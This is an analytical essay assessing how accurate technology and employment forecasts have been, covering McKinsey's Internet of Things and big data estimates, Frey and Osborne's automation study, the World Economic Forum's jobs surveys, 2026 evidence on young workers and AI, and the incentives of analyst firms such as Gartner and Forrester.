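The report offered to help leaders decide which technologies would matter to them, so its figures can also be judged by whether they directed readers to the right ones. Knowledge work had about 24 times the potential of wind and solar power, at the midpoints of their ranges. But solar and wind supplied a slightly larger share of electricity than McKinsey had projected for 2025. If McKinsey's value for that electricity was about right, renewables captured their full $0.2 trillion to $0.3 trillion, and knowledge work captured only about twice as much.

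## What McKinsey found when it checked its own figures

McKinsey has checked at least two of its large estimates to see how much of the value people had captured. In 2016 it reviewed its 2011 figures for big data, the analysis of very large collections of records to guide decisions, and in 2021 it reviewed its 2015 figures for the Internet of Things. The 2021 review also shows how much of the error came from scale, adoption and gain per use, which outsiders cannot work out from the published totals.

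### A forecast that went up and came back down

In 2013 the McKinsey Global Institute put the potential impact of the Internet of Things in 2025 at $2.7 trillion to $6.2 trillion. Two years later it raised the figure to $3.9 trillion to $11.1 trillion. Its researchers said in Fortune (2015) that they had looked at more than 150 applications that already existed or could be in wide use within ten years. They concluded in their report that "the hype may actually understate the full potential" (quoted in Kinney, 2015, *IoT potentially worth $11T by 2025*).

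Chui, Collins and Patel (2021), in *The Internet of Things*, repeated the exercise for McKinsey with the same method.

| Year | 2015 estimate, $ trillion | 2021 estimate, $ trillion | Change, low end | Change, high end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1.1–3.6 | 0.74–1.6 | −32% | −56% |
| 2025 | 3.9–11.1 | 2.8–6.3 | −28% | −44% |

The new range for 2025 is almost the same as the one from 2013. The match is partly a coincidence because the lists of applications were different, but the 2015 increase still made the forecast worse. IHS Automotive made a similar mistake in the same period when it more than doubled its forecast for driverless cars.

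Only the first row of the table compares a forecast with figures for a year that had already passed. The second row compares an old forecast with a newer one, which may also be wrong.

### Three figures for 2020

The review's summary says that the Internet of Things had captured $1.6 trillion of value by the end of 2020, in the lower end of the range McKinsey forecast in 2015. But $1.6 trillion is the top of the review's own range for 2020. A later passage gives $1.3 trillion, without explaining the difference.

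How accurate the 2015 forecast looks depends on which figure is used for the outcome. An outcome of $1.6 trillion is a fifth of the way up the 2015 range, and $1.3 trillion is less than a tenth of the way up. The bottom of the new range, $740 billion, is a third below the bottom of the 2015 range. Based on the midpoints of the two ranges, people had captured half of the potential that McKinsey estimated in 2015.

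Chui and colleagues note that their percentages use the maximum estimates unless they say otherwise, so quoting the maximum for 2020 fits their general practice. But it is a poor choice for a figure described as "captured", and one of their own charts labels the same numbers "potential economic value". McKinsey's *The accelerating value of the Internet of Things* later said the value could reach $5.5 trillion to $12.6 trillion by 2030, up from $1.6 trillion, which compares both ends of the new range with the top of the old one. In the review, the low and high estimates each grow seven- to eightfold over the decade.

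### Adoption was the larger error

According to the review, slower adoption explains 75% of the fall in the maximum for 2025, and lower gain per use explains the other 25%. These shares leave out changes in scale, such as slower economic growth or a lower oil price, which had little effect overall.

Lower adoption accounts for about $3.6 trillion of the $4.8 trillion fall in the maximum, and lower gain per use accounts for the other $1.2 trillion. The split depends slightly on which input is corrected first, because the method multiplies them. Either way, estimated adoption in the optimistic case is now about a third lower than in the 2015 report, and the estimated gain where people use the devices is 11% to 16% lower.

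The errors behind these averages partly cancelled out. Adoption of air-quality monitoring and of sensors that help farmers increase their yields was faster than expected, while shops were much slower to start sending customers personalised offers as they walked around the store. Adaptive traffic lights were more useful than expected. In factories, predictive maintenance, which uses sensors to tell when a machine is about to fail, was adopted less than expected and produced smaller gains per use.

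For knowledge work, by contrast, the largest error was in the gain per use. One likely reason is that many Internet of Things applications were already running somewhere in 2015, so forecasters could see roughly how much those applications saved, whereas the software expected to take over so much knowledge work did not exist in 2013.

The 75% may also overstate how far low adoption was a problem separate from disappointing gains. Suppose a factory tests sensors that should save $1 million a year. In the test they save $300,000 and cost $400,000 to run, so the factory drops them. McKinsey counts only use beyond pilots, so this factory lowers the adoption figure but not the estimated gain per use, even though it stopped because the gain was too small. The review reports that costs in factories are often higher than pilots had suggested and that a third of applications fail at the pilot stage,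 so cases like this may be common.

### Factories, vehicles and homes

McKinsey divides the Internet of Things by where people use it. "Factories" includes farms and hospitals, because they also follow standard routines. "Outside" includes railways, shipping routes and roads between cities.

| Setting | 2015 estimate for 2020, $ billion | 2021 estimate for 2020, $ billion | Change in the 2025 maximum |
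|---|---|---|---|
| Factories | 350–1,075 | 140–360 | −53% |
| Human health | 60–540 | 120–280 | −51% |
| Work sites | 100–180 | 40–130 | −14% |
| Cities | 120–730 | 160–290 | −50% |
| Retail | 90–250 | 50–110 | −49% |
| Outside | 160–240 | 50–100 | −49% |
| Homes | 60–100 | 90–160 | +50% |
| Vehicles | 130–460 | 70–120 | −54% |
| Offices | 20–50 | 10–40 | +56% |

In two settings, vehicles and outside, even the top of the new range for 2020 is below the bottom of the old one. For factories, the two ranges barely overlap. According to the review, factories generated about $360 billion in 2020, against a forecast of at least $350 billion, but $360 billion is the top of the new range.

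Factories have the largest effect on the total. McKinsey's maximum estimate for them in 2025 fell from $3.7 trillion to $1.75 trillion, which was about 40% of the total net reduction. Lower adoption accounted for 37 percentage points of that 53% drop, smaller gains per use for 14, and smaller scale for two.

More than 70% of manufacturers had got stuck at the pilot stage, which the review calls "pilot purgatory". Factory machines last a long time, so owners usually have to fit sensors to existing machines of different ages and makes, sometimes without stopping production for long, and then get the data into older computer systems. Across all settings, 80% to 90% of installations were in existing facilities, and almost every large installation needed custom work. A pilot on one production line can avoid much of this, so it is a poor guide to what the same system will cost in 20 plants.

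The review's explanation for vehicles is that self-driving proved harder than expected, both technically and in dealing with regulators. The technical difficulty is hard to reconcile with the review's general conclusion that technology is not holding back the Internet of Things. That conclusion may be right for a temperature sensor in a warehouse, but self-driving cars were still a research problem, and factories had technical trouble combining data from different machines.

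Homes are the only setting where the estimates rose for both years. The share of households in developed countries with robot vacuum cleaners and similar devices rose from 3% to 10%, and voice assistants also became popular. A household can buy a robot vacuum cleaner on its own and use it the same day, without connecting it to old machinery. But homes are a small part of the total. Their maximum estimate for 2025 rose by $170 billion, less than a tenth of the drop in the estimate for factories.

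McKinsey raised its 2025 figures for offices, even though offices had fallen short in 2020, because it expected their growth to speed up. The increase for offices therefore rests only on a forecast, while the increase for homes also rests on estimated past growth.

### The obstacle behind the high figures

Many of these devices are worth more if they can exchange data with devices from other makers. McKinsey calls this interoperability, and found in 2015 that about 62% of the potential value depended on it. In 2021, Chui and colleagues still listed the lack of interoperability among the main obstacles, because many suppliers keep their systems closed to retain customers.

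McKinsey's estimates for 2030 depend heavily on devices working together. Value that requires this makes up 25% of the low estimate of $5.5 trillion and up to 74% of the high estimate of $12.6 trillion. Without it, the low estimate falls to about $4.1 trillion and the high estimate to about $3.3 trillion, so it accounts for practically all of the difference between the two. A reader who doubts that suppliers will open their systems can ignore the upper part of the range.

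### Big data after five years

McKinsey's 2011 report estimated what better use of data could be worth in five areas. *The Age of Analytics* (2016) revisited all five and estimated how much of that value organisations had captured.

| Area | Potential according to the 2011 report | Share captured by 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Location services | $100 billion or more in revenue for providers, up to $700 billion in value for users | 50–60% |
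| US retail | Operating margins up to 60% higher | 30–40% |
| Manufacturing | Product development costs up to 50% lower, among other savings | 20–30% |
| European public sector | About €250 billion a year | 10–20% |
| US health care | About $300 billion a year | 10–20% |

Location services depended on little more than people buying smartphones with GPS, which they were already doing. A company could then build a map or taxi app around the data from its first day. TDWI's *Great Analytics Requires Difficult Organizational Transformation*, an article for data professionals, describes how McKinsey contrasts such "digital natives" with older organisations that have to rebuild their computer systems and change how their staff work. Retail has both kinds of company, which may be why it comes second.

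In health care and government, the people who would have to change often have little reason to. An American hospital that uses patient records to prevent a readmission may lose the fee for that stay, while the insurer keeps the saving. Hospitals also have trouble sharing data with one another. They also did poorly in the later review, which lists managing hospital operations among the large applications that spread much more slowly than expected.

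The division between old and new organisations has exceptions, though not all of them last. McKinsey named General Electric as an established company that had managed the change, but GE scaled back its industrial software business in 2018.

The phrase "share captured" implies that the estimated potential was right and that organisations were slow to reach it. TDWI calls it a "not-uncontroversial assumption" that companies could meet the 2011 targets at all. If US health care captured 15% of $300 billion, hospitals may have left $255 billion unclaimed, or the true potential may have been much smaller. The audit cannot show which is true. National statistics cannot either, because 10% to 20% of $300 billion is only 1% to 2% of what Americans spent on health care in 2016.

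A forecast with a low share after five years could also still come true later, since adoption usually starts slowly. The big data shares are more useful for ranking the five areas than for judging whether the 2011 totals were reasonable.

### Experts marking experts

McKinsey assessed its own work in both cases, and Michael Chui co-wrote both the 2015 forecast and the 2021 review. The review is still useful because it lists the old and new figures for each setting side by side, so readers can see that the headline number for 2020 is a maximum.

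More seriously, nobody measured the outcome. The review's adoption and gain figures for 2020, like those for 2025 and 2030, are the collective judgement of experts in each field. The high estimate is 2.2 times the low one for 2020 and 2.3 times for 2030, so the experts were almost as unsure about the year just ending as about a year a decade away. Errors normally grow the further ahead a forecast reaches, so the range for 2030 is probably much too narrow.

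Some of the evidence on gain per use also comes from factories that McKinsey and the World Economic Forum selected as models for others. At a Schneider Electric plant in France, one of the review's examples, sensors cut energy costs by 10%, and augmented reality, which overlays digital information on what a worker sees, cut the time to diagnose and repair faults by 20%. Such plants show what is possible, but the average factory may save less. A better check would compare repair costs at similar plants with and without a few specific applications, such as predictive maintenance, and include plants that abandoned them after a pilot.

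Both reviews found that organisations had captured much less than the potential, then described larger opportunities ahead. *The Age of Analytics* argued that new uses of data had appeared since 2011. The 2021 review estimated a value of $5.5 trillion to $12.6 trillion for 2030, and Axios put the maximum in its headline, *Internet of Things projected to generate up to $12.6 trillion by 2030* (2021). That maximum is higher than the $11.1 trillion from 2015 only because it is for a later year. At the review's growth rates, value would reach the 2015 figures for 2025 between mid-2027 and early 2029, so McKinsey had in effect postponed its forecast by two and a half to four years.

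The review's growth rates were also higher than those in the forecast it corrected. The 2015 figures implied that value would grow by 25% to 29% a year between 2020 and 2025, while the new ones imply 30% to 32%, from a lower starting point.

Device counts allow a rough check of the review's range for 2025, $2.8 trillion to $6.3 trillion. The number of connected devices, excluding phones and computers, rose from 11.7 billion in 2020 to about 21 billion in 2025, or 12% a year. If the average device was worth as much in 2025 as in 2020, the total value was $1.3 trillion to $2.9 trillion, so only the top of this range reaches the bottom of the review's. To match the review's range at both ends, the average device would have had to become more than twice as valuable. That could have happened, because better software can get more out of the same sensor, and a light bulb and a jet engine monitor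 each add one to the count despite their different values.

McKinsey's *What is the Internet of Things*, an explainer on its website, still gives a potential value of up to $12.5 trillion in 2030. If the rough figures for 2025 are about right, value would have to grow by a third every year to reach that.

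## Forecasting job losses

*The Future of Employment* (2013), by the Oxford University researchers Frey and Osborne, estimated that 47% of US jobs were exposed to automation. The estimate is the best-known job figure of the 2010s, and many people misread it as a forecast of job losses.

### Where the 47% came from

Frey and Osborne used O\*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks of each occupation and rates the abilities it requires. They picked the 70 occupations they felt surest about from the 702 that were usable. They and a group of machine-learning researchers then labelled each occupation 1 if the best equipment of the day could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if not.

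They also chose nine O\*NET ratings for abilities they expected machines to go on lacking: perception and manipulation (such as finger dexterity), creativity (such as originality) and social intelligence (such as persuasion). A statistical model learned how these ratings related to the 70 labels, then gave each of the 702 occupations a score f, which it converted into a probability:

probability of automation = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

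A score of 0 means 50%, and a score of 2 means 88%. Frey and Osborne counted every job in an occupation above 70% as high risk, and those occupations employed 47% of American workers in 2010.

*The Future of Employment* tested its model by training it on half of the labelled occupations and having it classify the other half, and repeated this 100 times. Given one occupation labelled automatable and one labelled not automatable, the model rated the first as more automatable about 89% of the time. So the labels followed a consistent pattern, but the test could not show whether they were right.

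Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, doubt some of the researchers' labels. For example, the researchers labelled accountants and auditors as fully automatable, although that work includes interviewing staff and advising on financial systems. The wording of the labelling question also required them to assume that the data would be available, which leaves out the work of collecting it. The estimated share of jobs at high risk also depends heavily on the cut-off. Coelli and Borland calculate that it is 64% with a cut-off of 50%, and 31% with a cut-off of 90%.

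Frey and Osborne wrote that the jobs could be automated "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", and that they were not trying to forecast how the mix of occupations would change. But they made their estimates easier to misread as such a forecast by calling their probabilities a rough timeline and saying they expected machines to replace the most exposed occupations "relatively soon", starting with most transport and office support workers.

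### From exposure to loss

The think tank ITIF complained in *Unfortunately Technology Will Not Eliminate Many Jobs* (2017) that virtually every article on technology and jobs cited the Oxford figure. Coelli and Borland found more than 4,100 citations of the Oxford study by August 2019. They also listed researchers who had applied its American probabilities to other countries, including Germany, Japan, Singapore, South Africa and 40 developing countries.

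Even specialists blurred the distinction between jobs at risk and predicted job losses. An article from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics describes the 47% figure as jobs at risk in one place and as a "forecast of a 47-percent decline in the total number of jobs" in another.

The share of jobs exposed to automation can be much larger than the share lost. Suppose machines could do all the work of 100,000 clerks. Over 20 years, employers of half the clerks install the machines and keep one clerk in five for difficult cases, which removes 40,000 jobs and leaves 60,000. The service gets cheaper, so customers use more of it, and employers need 25% more clerks than they otherwise would. That brings the total to 75,000, a 25% loss in an occupation that was 100% exposed.

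A 47% loss was also unlikely given how fast occupations had shrunk in the past. An occupation has to shrink by about a quarter per decade to lose nearly half its jobs in 20 years. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, only 15% of US occupations shrank that fast between 1999 and 2018, and they had accounted for 9% of jobs. For total employment to fall at that rate, the average occupation would have had to shrink as fast as those did.

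### Re-estimates based on tasks

Two people with the same job title often do different tasks. Melanie Arntz and colleagues therefore used an OECD survey in which workers report their own tasks. They estimated how those tasks related to Frey and Osborne's automation probabilities, calculated a new probability for each worker, and found only 9% of US jobs at high risk. A later OECD estimate was 10% for the United States and 14% across the countries it covered (Hyee, OECD). Another third of jobs were at risk of significant change (Broecke, OECD).

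The drop from 47% to about 10% does not necessarily refute Frey and Osborne's estimate. Coelli and Borland suspect that most of the gap between their figure and the 9% comes from coarse data. The survey sorts workers into 39 occupational groups. If half of a group works in an occupation with a 95% probability of automation and half in one with 15%, and the survey's questions do not distinguish between the two occupations, everyone is assigned about 55% and nobody passes the 70% cut-off. The re-estimates also start from Frey and Osborne's judgements about which jobs machines can do, so any mistakes in those judgements affect the re-estimates too.

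### Did high-risk jobs decline?

In *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021), Alexandre Georgieff and Laura Milanez compared predicted risk with employment in 21 countries from 2012 to 2019. Employment grew by 6% in high-risk jobs and by 18% in low-risk ones. High-risk employment therefore ended about 10% lower than if it had grown as fast as low-risk employment (1.06 ÷ 1.18 = 0.90). Total employment rose in every country, and countries with more high-risk jobs did no worse than others. According to Marrison's summary, prospects worsened for some groups, including clerical workers, skilled farm workers, and metal and machinery workers.

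Coelli and Borland ran a similar test on 701 US occupations from 2013 to 2018. High-risk occupations grew by about 7.4% and the rest by 10.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The link between risk and growth was clearer when they used the full range of probabilities. Growth was 6.6 percentage points lower for an occupation rated at 100% than for one rated at 0%.

Coelli and Borland then compared the probabilities with a simple baseline that economists had used since 2003, a decade before Frey and Osborne's forecast. It sorts jobs into four groups by whether they are routine and whether they are manual or mental. Routine mental jobs, mostly in offices and sales, grew by about 1%, while the other three groups grew by 11% to 12%. Once Coelli and Borland accounted for these groups, Frey and Osborne's 702 probabilities added no statistically significant predictive power.

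Both tests end before the pandemic and the release of ChatGPT, only five to seven years into a period that Frey and Osborne thought might last 20 years.

### Named occupations

The Bureau of Labor Statistics article tracks 27 occupations that writers on automation had used as examples. The table shows some of them next to the probabilities in Frey and Osborne's appendix. The last column covers a period that starts five years before their paper, so it is only a rough test of those probabilities.

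| Occupation | Probability of automation | Change in US jobs, 1999–2009 | Change in US jobs, 2008–18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 99% | −37% | −51% |
| Tax preparers | 99% | +5% | −10% |
| Loan officers | 98% | +49% | −4% |
| Cashiers | 97% | +9% | +3% |
| Paralegals | 94% | +40% | +14% |
| Freight and stock movers | 85% | +5% | +27% |
| Heavy truck drivers | 79% | 0% | +9% |
| Customer service staff | 55% | +23% | +32% |
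| Computer programmers | 48% | −30% | −41% |
| Translators | 38% | +193% | +49% |
| Journalists | 11% | −20% | −28% |
| All occupations | | +10% | +7% |

The forecast for telemarketers looks the most accurate, but their numbers had already fallen by more than a third in the decade before, so extending the trend would have given the same answer. Programmers and journalists had lower probabilities than truck drivers, but they lost a large share of their jobs while the number of truck drivers grew. Total employment in the 27 occupations grew by 7.5%, slightly faster than US employment as a whole.

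The bureau's own ten-year projections predicted total employment in the group well but employment in individual occupations poorly. The bureau projected 7.8% growth for the whole group, but an 11% decline for telemarketers and a 3% decline for programmers. It also projected a slight decline for freight and stock movers, who instead gained more than 600,000 jobs.

By 2023, ten years after the Oxford paper, the number of cashiers had fallen to about 3.3 million, from about 3.6 million in 2019. Over the same four years, the number of heavy truck drivers rose from about 1.9 million to 2.0 million. These official figures exclude the self-employed.

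### The Future of Jobs reports

The World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs* reports gave forecasts with numbers and dates. The Forum asked personnel and strategy executives at large companies how they expected their workforces to change, then scaled up the answers.

| Report | Companies | Target date | Jobs lost, million | Jobs created, million | Net change, million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 371 | 2020 | 7.1 | 2.0 | −5.1 |
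| 2018 | 313 | 2022 | 75 | 133 | +58 |
| 2020 | 291 | 2025 | 85 | 97 | +12 |

The reports covered different sets of countries and used different methods, so the increase from 7 million to 75 million lost jobs does not measure how much employers' expectations changed.

Scaling up the survey results magnifies small errors. In 2018 the surveyed companies, which had more than 15 million employees, expected to cut 0.98 million jobs and add 1.74 million. The forum's totals are about 76 times as large. If the companies together overstated their cuts by 100,000, the published figure would be 7.6 million too high. Large companies may also automate at a different pace from the smaller ones that did not take part.

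The pandemic prevents a fair test of the World Economic Forum's 2016 forecast of a net loss of 5.1 million jobs in 15 economies by 2020. That loss was only 0.3% of the 1.86 billion workers in those economies, and the International Labour Organization estimates that world employment fell by 114 million in 2020. Ending the comparison in 2019 avoids the lockdowns but leaves out the forecast's last year. By 2019, the United States alone had about 9 million more jobs than in 2015. It had also added about 550,000 computer and mathematical jobs, more than the 405,000 the forum expected in all 15 economies by 2020. The forum expected two-thirds of the lost jobs to be in offices and administration, but the United States had about 22 million such jobs in both 2015 and 2018. The US figures are evidence against the forecast, though they cover only one of the 15 economies.

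Nobody could check the forecasts of 75 million and 85 million displaced jobs, even without a pandemic, because no statistical office counts jobs displaced by machines. Suppose 15 of a bank's 100 clerks retire, and the bank buys software instead of replacing them and hires ten data analysts. Official figures would show 15 fewer clerks and ten more analysts, just as they would if the bank had lost customers and opened a research department. The net figures are no easier to check. World employment normally grows by roughly 30 million a year as the population grows, so a net gain of 12 million over five years would be impossible to distinguish from normal growth.

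The forum repeated one of its questions, so we can check that part of its forecasts. In 2018, companies estimated that machines did 29% of the work, measured in hours, and expected 42% by 2022. In the 2023 report, companies put the share of tasks done by machines at 34%. The forecast was 8 percentage points too high, while a forecast of no change would have been 5 points too low. In 2020, companies expected the share to rise from 33% to 47% by 2025. The 2025 report used new categories, with 22% of tasks done by technology, 47% by people, and 30% by both together. Even if half of the shared tasks are counted as done by machines, the machine share is 37%, which is below the forecast.

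Each survey collected estimates from different companies, so a change of a point or two means little. Still, executives twice expected automation to speed up far more than later respondents reported, even though they partly controlled the outcome. The pandemic does little to explain the gap, since many companies bought more software during it.

### Young workers in 2026

Generative AI is now used in the office jobs that Frey and Osborne expected to be automated early. The strongest evidence that it has affected employment is for people starting their careers.

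Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used monthly payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million US workers. They ranked occupations by AI exposure and divided them into five groups. Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). A little under half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, so 19% does not mean that one in five young workers lost a job.

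The employment gap among younger workers had been 15% a year earlier. It came mainly from reduced hiring, and the declines were concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks rather than assist with them. Older workers showed no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment grew by about 4% in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI, compared with 6% for the whole sample. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread displacement.

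They do not claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, and it is larger in their sample than in national surveys. Some of the gap also emerged before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. But it kept growing long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they exclude technology companies and computer occupations.

French data show a similar change in hiring. *Generative AI* (October 2026), by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues and published by France's central bank, reports that permanent hires of young people have fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since late 2022. But fewer contracts are also ending, and total employment at companies that use AI intensively does not differ significantly from that at other companies.

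The press again reported a fall in hiring as job losses. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reported 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. The headline of Rahmoune's *Alerte sur l'emploi des jeunes* (2026) was that AI had "destroyed" 75,000 contracts a year, and Delacroix's (2026) was that it "steals" 75,000 jobs a year from young graduates. But hiring can fall without employment falling, for example when a company hires ten fewer people because ten fewer have left.

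The evidence from Canada is weaker still. A November 2026 study by Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI was to blame for the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense. A weak economy was an important cause of the recent rise in youth unemployment, which is much more sensitive to the business cycle than unemployment among prime-age workers. In an earlier study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), Tahsin Mehdi and Marc Frenette found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. The Bank of Canada, however, finds that unemployed people from highly exposed occupations are having increasing trouble finding work. Both findings could be true, because employment can hold steady while employers stop filling vacancies.

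### Wrong jobs or wrong dates?

Frey and Osborne's "decade or two" ends between 2023 and 2033, so their timing could still be partly right. They expected most transport and office support workers to be replaced relatively soon, which was too early. Their predictions of which occupations would be automated have a mixed record, with different errors for office, manual and creative work.

Past forecasts were broadly right about clerical work. Clerical jobs were among those with worsening prospects in OECD countries before the pandemic. Loupia (2026) reports in *Les femmes occupent 63 % des postes les plus exposés à l’IA* that accounting, administrative and secretarial staff also top a new French ranking of exposure to generative AI. But the ranking is another estimate of exposure, so it cannot confirm that the jobs will disappear.

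For manual work, Frey and Osborne's written analysis was more accurate than their model's estimates. They wrote that robots would probably not fully master perception and manipulation within a decade or two, which has held up so far. Yet their model gave jobs that require more dexterity a higher probability of automation, on average. Coelli and Borland trace this to the original 70 labels, which were unrelated to dexterity. The model gave landscapers a 95% probability of automation and fast-food workers 92%. From 2008 to 2018, the number of landscapers stayed flat, and fast-food and counter jobs grew by 30%.

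Frey and Osborne predicted that algorithms would learn to write programs and suggested that much of software engineers' work might soon be automatable, but their model gave software developers a 4% to 13% probability of automation. The French statistical office INSEE (2026) identifies computer programming as the clearest case of falling employment in an industry exposed to AI, in both France and the United States, even though the industry's output is growing. Frey and Osborne also thought machines were unlikely to take over highly creative jobs in the coming decades, but systems that write and draw on request arrived within ten years.

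The 2018 OECD estimate was more accurate about age. According to the Business Council of British Columbia's *Automation Trends Around the World* (2018), it showed the highest risk in entry-level jobs. But it predicted that AI would mainly affect low-skilled work, whereas the American gap is in occupations that rely on knowledge taught in formal education. None of these forecasts gave a figure for hiring, so none can be scored on the change in hiring, which is the easiest change to see in 2026.

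## How the business of selling forecasts shapes them

McKinsey's trillion-dollar estimates and the World Economic Forum's tipping-point forecasts were free to read, so someone other than the reader paid for them. What the funders wanted in return could affect what the forecasts contain.

### Who pays

McKinsey earns money by advising companies, and an executive who reads its free report on robots may hire the firm to plan for them. Governments often pay for forecasts directly. The US National Intelligence Council hired a contractor for its 2008 list, and Japan's government funds its Delphi surveys.

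Research firms such as Gartner and Forrester sell subscriptions that give clients reports on technology markets and conversations with the analysts who write them. Pollock and Williams, in *How Industry Analysts Shape the Digital Future*, describe a $6 billion industry of several hundred firms, led by Gartner. The clients include companies that buy technology and companies that sell it.

Some software vendors distribute research firms' forecasts. Apptio, which sells software for tracking technology spending, offers a Forrester report on AI as a free download in *Predictions 2026* and stresses that companies will have to prove AI is worth the money. Research firms usually charge for the right to distribute a report, which gives them a reason to write forecasts that help vendors sell their products.

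Conference organisers pay futurists to speak. In *Anyone can make a prediction*, Jim Carroll (2026) lists NASA among the organisations that have booked him over more than 35 years. A speaker has to convince the audience on the day, long before anyone can check the forecasts.

### Biases that would pay

Large numbers attract coverage, and headline writers chose the top of McKinsey's range in both 2013 and 2021. But nobody has shown that McKinsey's researchers raised their figures to get that attention, and in 2021 they sharply lowered their estimates for the Internet of Things.

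McKinsey probably did not widen its ranges to protect itself from being proved wrong. Some were very wide, which made them hard to refute, but the narrowest was for knowledge work, where people captured only a small part of the potential it had estimated. Researchers trying to protect themselves would probably have widened that one.

A firm also gains little from revisiting a forecast that failed. McKinsey has audited at least two of its large estimates, but nobody has counted how many forecasts firms never revisit.

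Clients have no reason to seek advice about a forecast that little will change, so the business may favour dramatic forecasts, including pessimistic ones. Forrester (2025), for example, predicted that companies would defer a quarter of their planned AI spending from 2026 to 2027, which is bad news for AI vendors but useful to anyone selling cost control.

### How analysts work

For *The business of expectations* (2010), Pollock and Williams spent almost a year observing an English council choose software, and they attended conferences where Gartner's analysts spoke. They studied Gartner wherever they could get access, because much of its analysts' work happens in private. Their cases show how Gartner can exert influence, but not how often it does so.

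The council favoured a young supplier and asked Gartner for a rating. Gartner's analysts had never heard of the company and advised that its proposal was not necessarily in the council's best interests. The supplier replied that Gartner had no category for what it sold. Another Gartner analyst then met the supplier, was impressed, and told the council not to read too much into the company being unknown. By then some of the council's team had become sceptical, and the council dropped the supplier.

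In this case, the lack of a category seems to have mattered more than any forecast. Pollock (2012) argues in *Why IT Vendors Should Take Industry Analysts (More) Seriously* that analysts can stifle novelty by naming and defining new technologies. Analysts also have a reason to keep naming new categories, since each one gives them another market to rank and report on.

Gartner's best-known ranking, the Magic Quadrant, rates suppliers on their vision and their ability to carry it out. One analyst told Pollock and Williams that reviewing a report takes 42 days, and that 16 or 17 people may check a controversial one. Suppliers check the rankings too, because a poor position can reduce their sales. A manager at one supplier complained that his company had disproved every sentence of an analyst's comments, and he believed this had only made the analyst more negative.

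Pollock and Williams found that long-range predictions face less scrutiny than rankings, and that their failure seems to do little harm to the firm that made them. A supplier hurt by a bad ranking will complain quickly, but people misled by a ten-year forecast may never connect their losses with it. In one example, a Gartner analyst reviewed his old forecasts in front of more than 200 people, including one from 1996 that distance learning would be a mainstream activity on 80% of campuses by 2001. Few in the audience thought it had come true, even about ten years after he made it. He then asked how many had courses that were partly online, saw a few more hands, and said that part of it was coming.

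Clients act on these forecasts. For *After Hype* (2026), Pollock and Williams interviewed analysts who work on Gartner's hype cycle. One had worked with large American banks that based their innovation budgets on the charts. Another recalled clients who bought a technology early because of its position on the chart and then could not use it. Analysts argue at length over each position, but one said they never move a technology backwards, because that would mean admitting a mistake. Gartner did, however, move two AI technologies back in 2024.

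### When a forecast helps to make itself true

If enough companies act on a forecast, they can make it come true. The usual example is Moore's law. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), a history of the law at Fairchild and Intel, describes it as a tool that Gordon Moore used to drive innovation, sell chips and beat competitors. Intel could not keep up the pace alone, because it depended on other companies for materials and manufacturing equipment. So Moore and his closest associates promoted the law throughout the industry and set up national and later international roadmaps.

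A semiconductor roadmap sets out what each part of the manufacturing process must achieve, and by when. A factory for smaller transistors needs new optics, chemicals and test equipment at the same time. A supplier has no customers if it finishes two years early, and may lose them to a rival if it finishes two years late. With a shared date, each company can invest expecting the others to be ready. Mollick (2006) describes how predictions based on Moore's law then become production goals, and how meeting those goals makes the law look more reliable.

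According to the National Academies' *International Technology Roadmaps*, leading chips in the mid-1990s had features 0.5 micrometres wide, and factories then under construction were due to reach 0.25 micrometres by the end of the decade, which they did.

Learning curves offer a rival explanation. Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* quotes the chip-industry executive Wally Rhines, who argues that the cost of an electronic switch has followed a learning curve since the days of vacuum tubes, before Moore made his prediction. Solar cells and batteries have also followed learning curves without a comparable roadmap, so chips would probably have become much cheaper without one too. The roadmap most likely contributed by coordinating suppliers, but there is no way to test how much that mattered.

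The companies following the roadmap could not make all of its predictions come true. Its 2001 edition projected clock speeds of nearly 29 gigahertz by 2016, but PC processors in 2016 ran at around 4 gigahertz because the companies could not stop faster chips from overheating.

Many people also expected a revolution in higher education that did not arrive on time. In the 1990s the governors of several western US states founded an online college, Western Governors University. The Gartner analyst with the old slides sat on the governors' task force and predicted that the college would have a dramatic effect on higher education. Worried university presidents asked him if they would have to compete with universities around the world. About a decade later he conceded that the college had not done much teaching, but said it had succeeded by making other universities think about technology.

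The university has since grown to more than 150,000 students, so the forecast was more accurate about the direction than the date. The roadmap had an advantage because the companies that believed it were the ones that had to do the work. The forecast lacked that advantage because the university needed students, and alarming the presidents of other universities did not bring them in.

### Forecasters who mark themselves

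Some forecasters publish their own results. Forrester's *How Accurate Were Our Predictions For 2025?* lists four hits and two misses.

| Forecast for 2025 | Forrester's mark | What a stricter marker might add |
|---|---|---|
| No ban or sale of TikTok in the US | Hit | A ban took effect in January and TikTok went offline for part of a day; the sale closed in January 2026 |
| Three in four companies that build ambitious AI agent systems on their own will fail | Hit | The evidence is a study of generative AI in general, with no separate figure for companies that built their own |
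| Starlink doubles its customers to 6 million | Hit | A clear hit, but the number had also doubled the year before |
| Fewer than 20% of companies bet on letting the product sell itself | Hit | The share fell from 25% to 13%, in Forrester's own survey |
| 30% more large-company technology chiefs take charge of the chief data officer | Miss | A clear miss, since the share fell |
| Big cloud companies miss their emissions goals but improve | Miss | The first half was right |

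Forrester deserves credit for publishing figures on its misses. But it chose these six predictions from a longer list and does not say how long the list was, so "four out of six" is not its overall hit rate. It also graded the predictions in October, with more than two months of the year left. The review ends by inviting readers to sign up for the 2026 predictions, most of which clients could read a week before everyone else.

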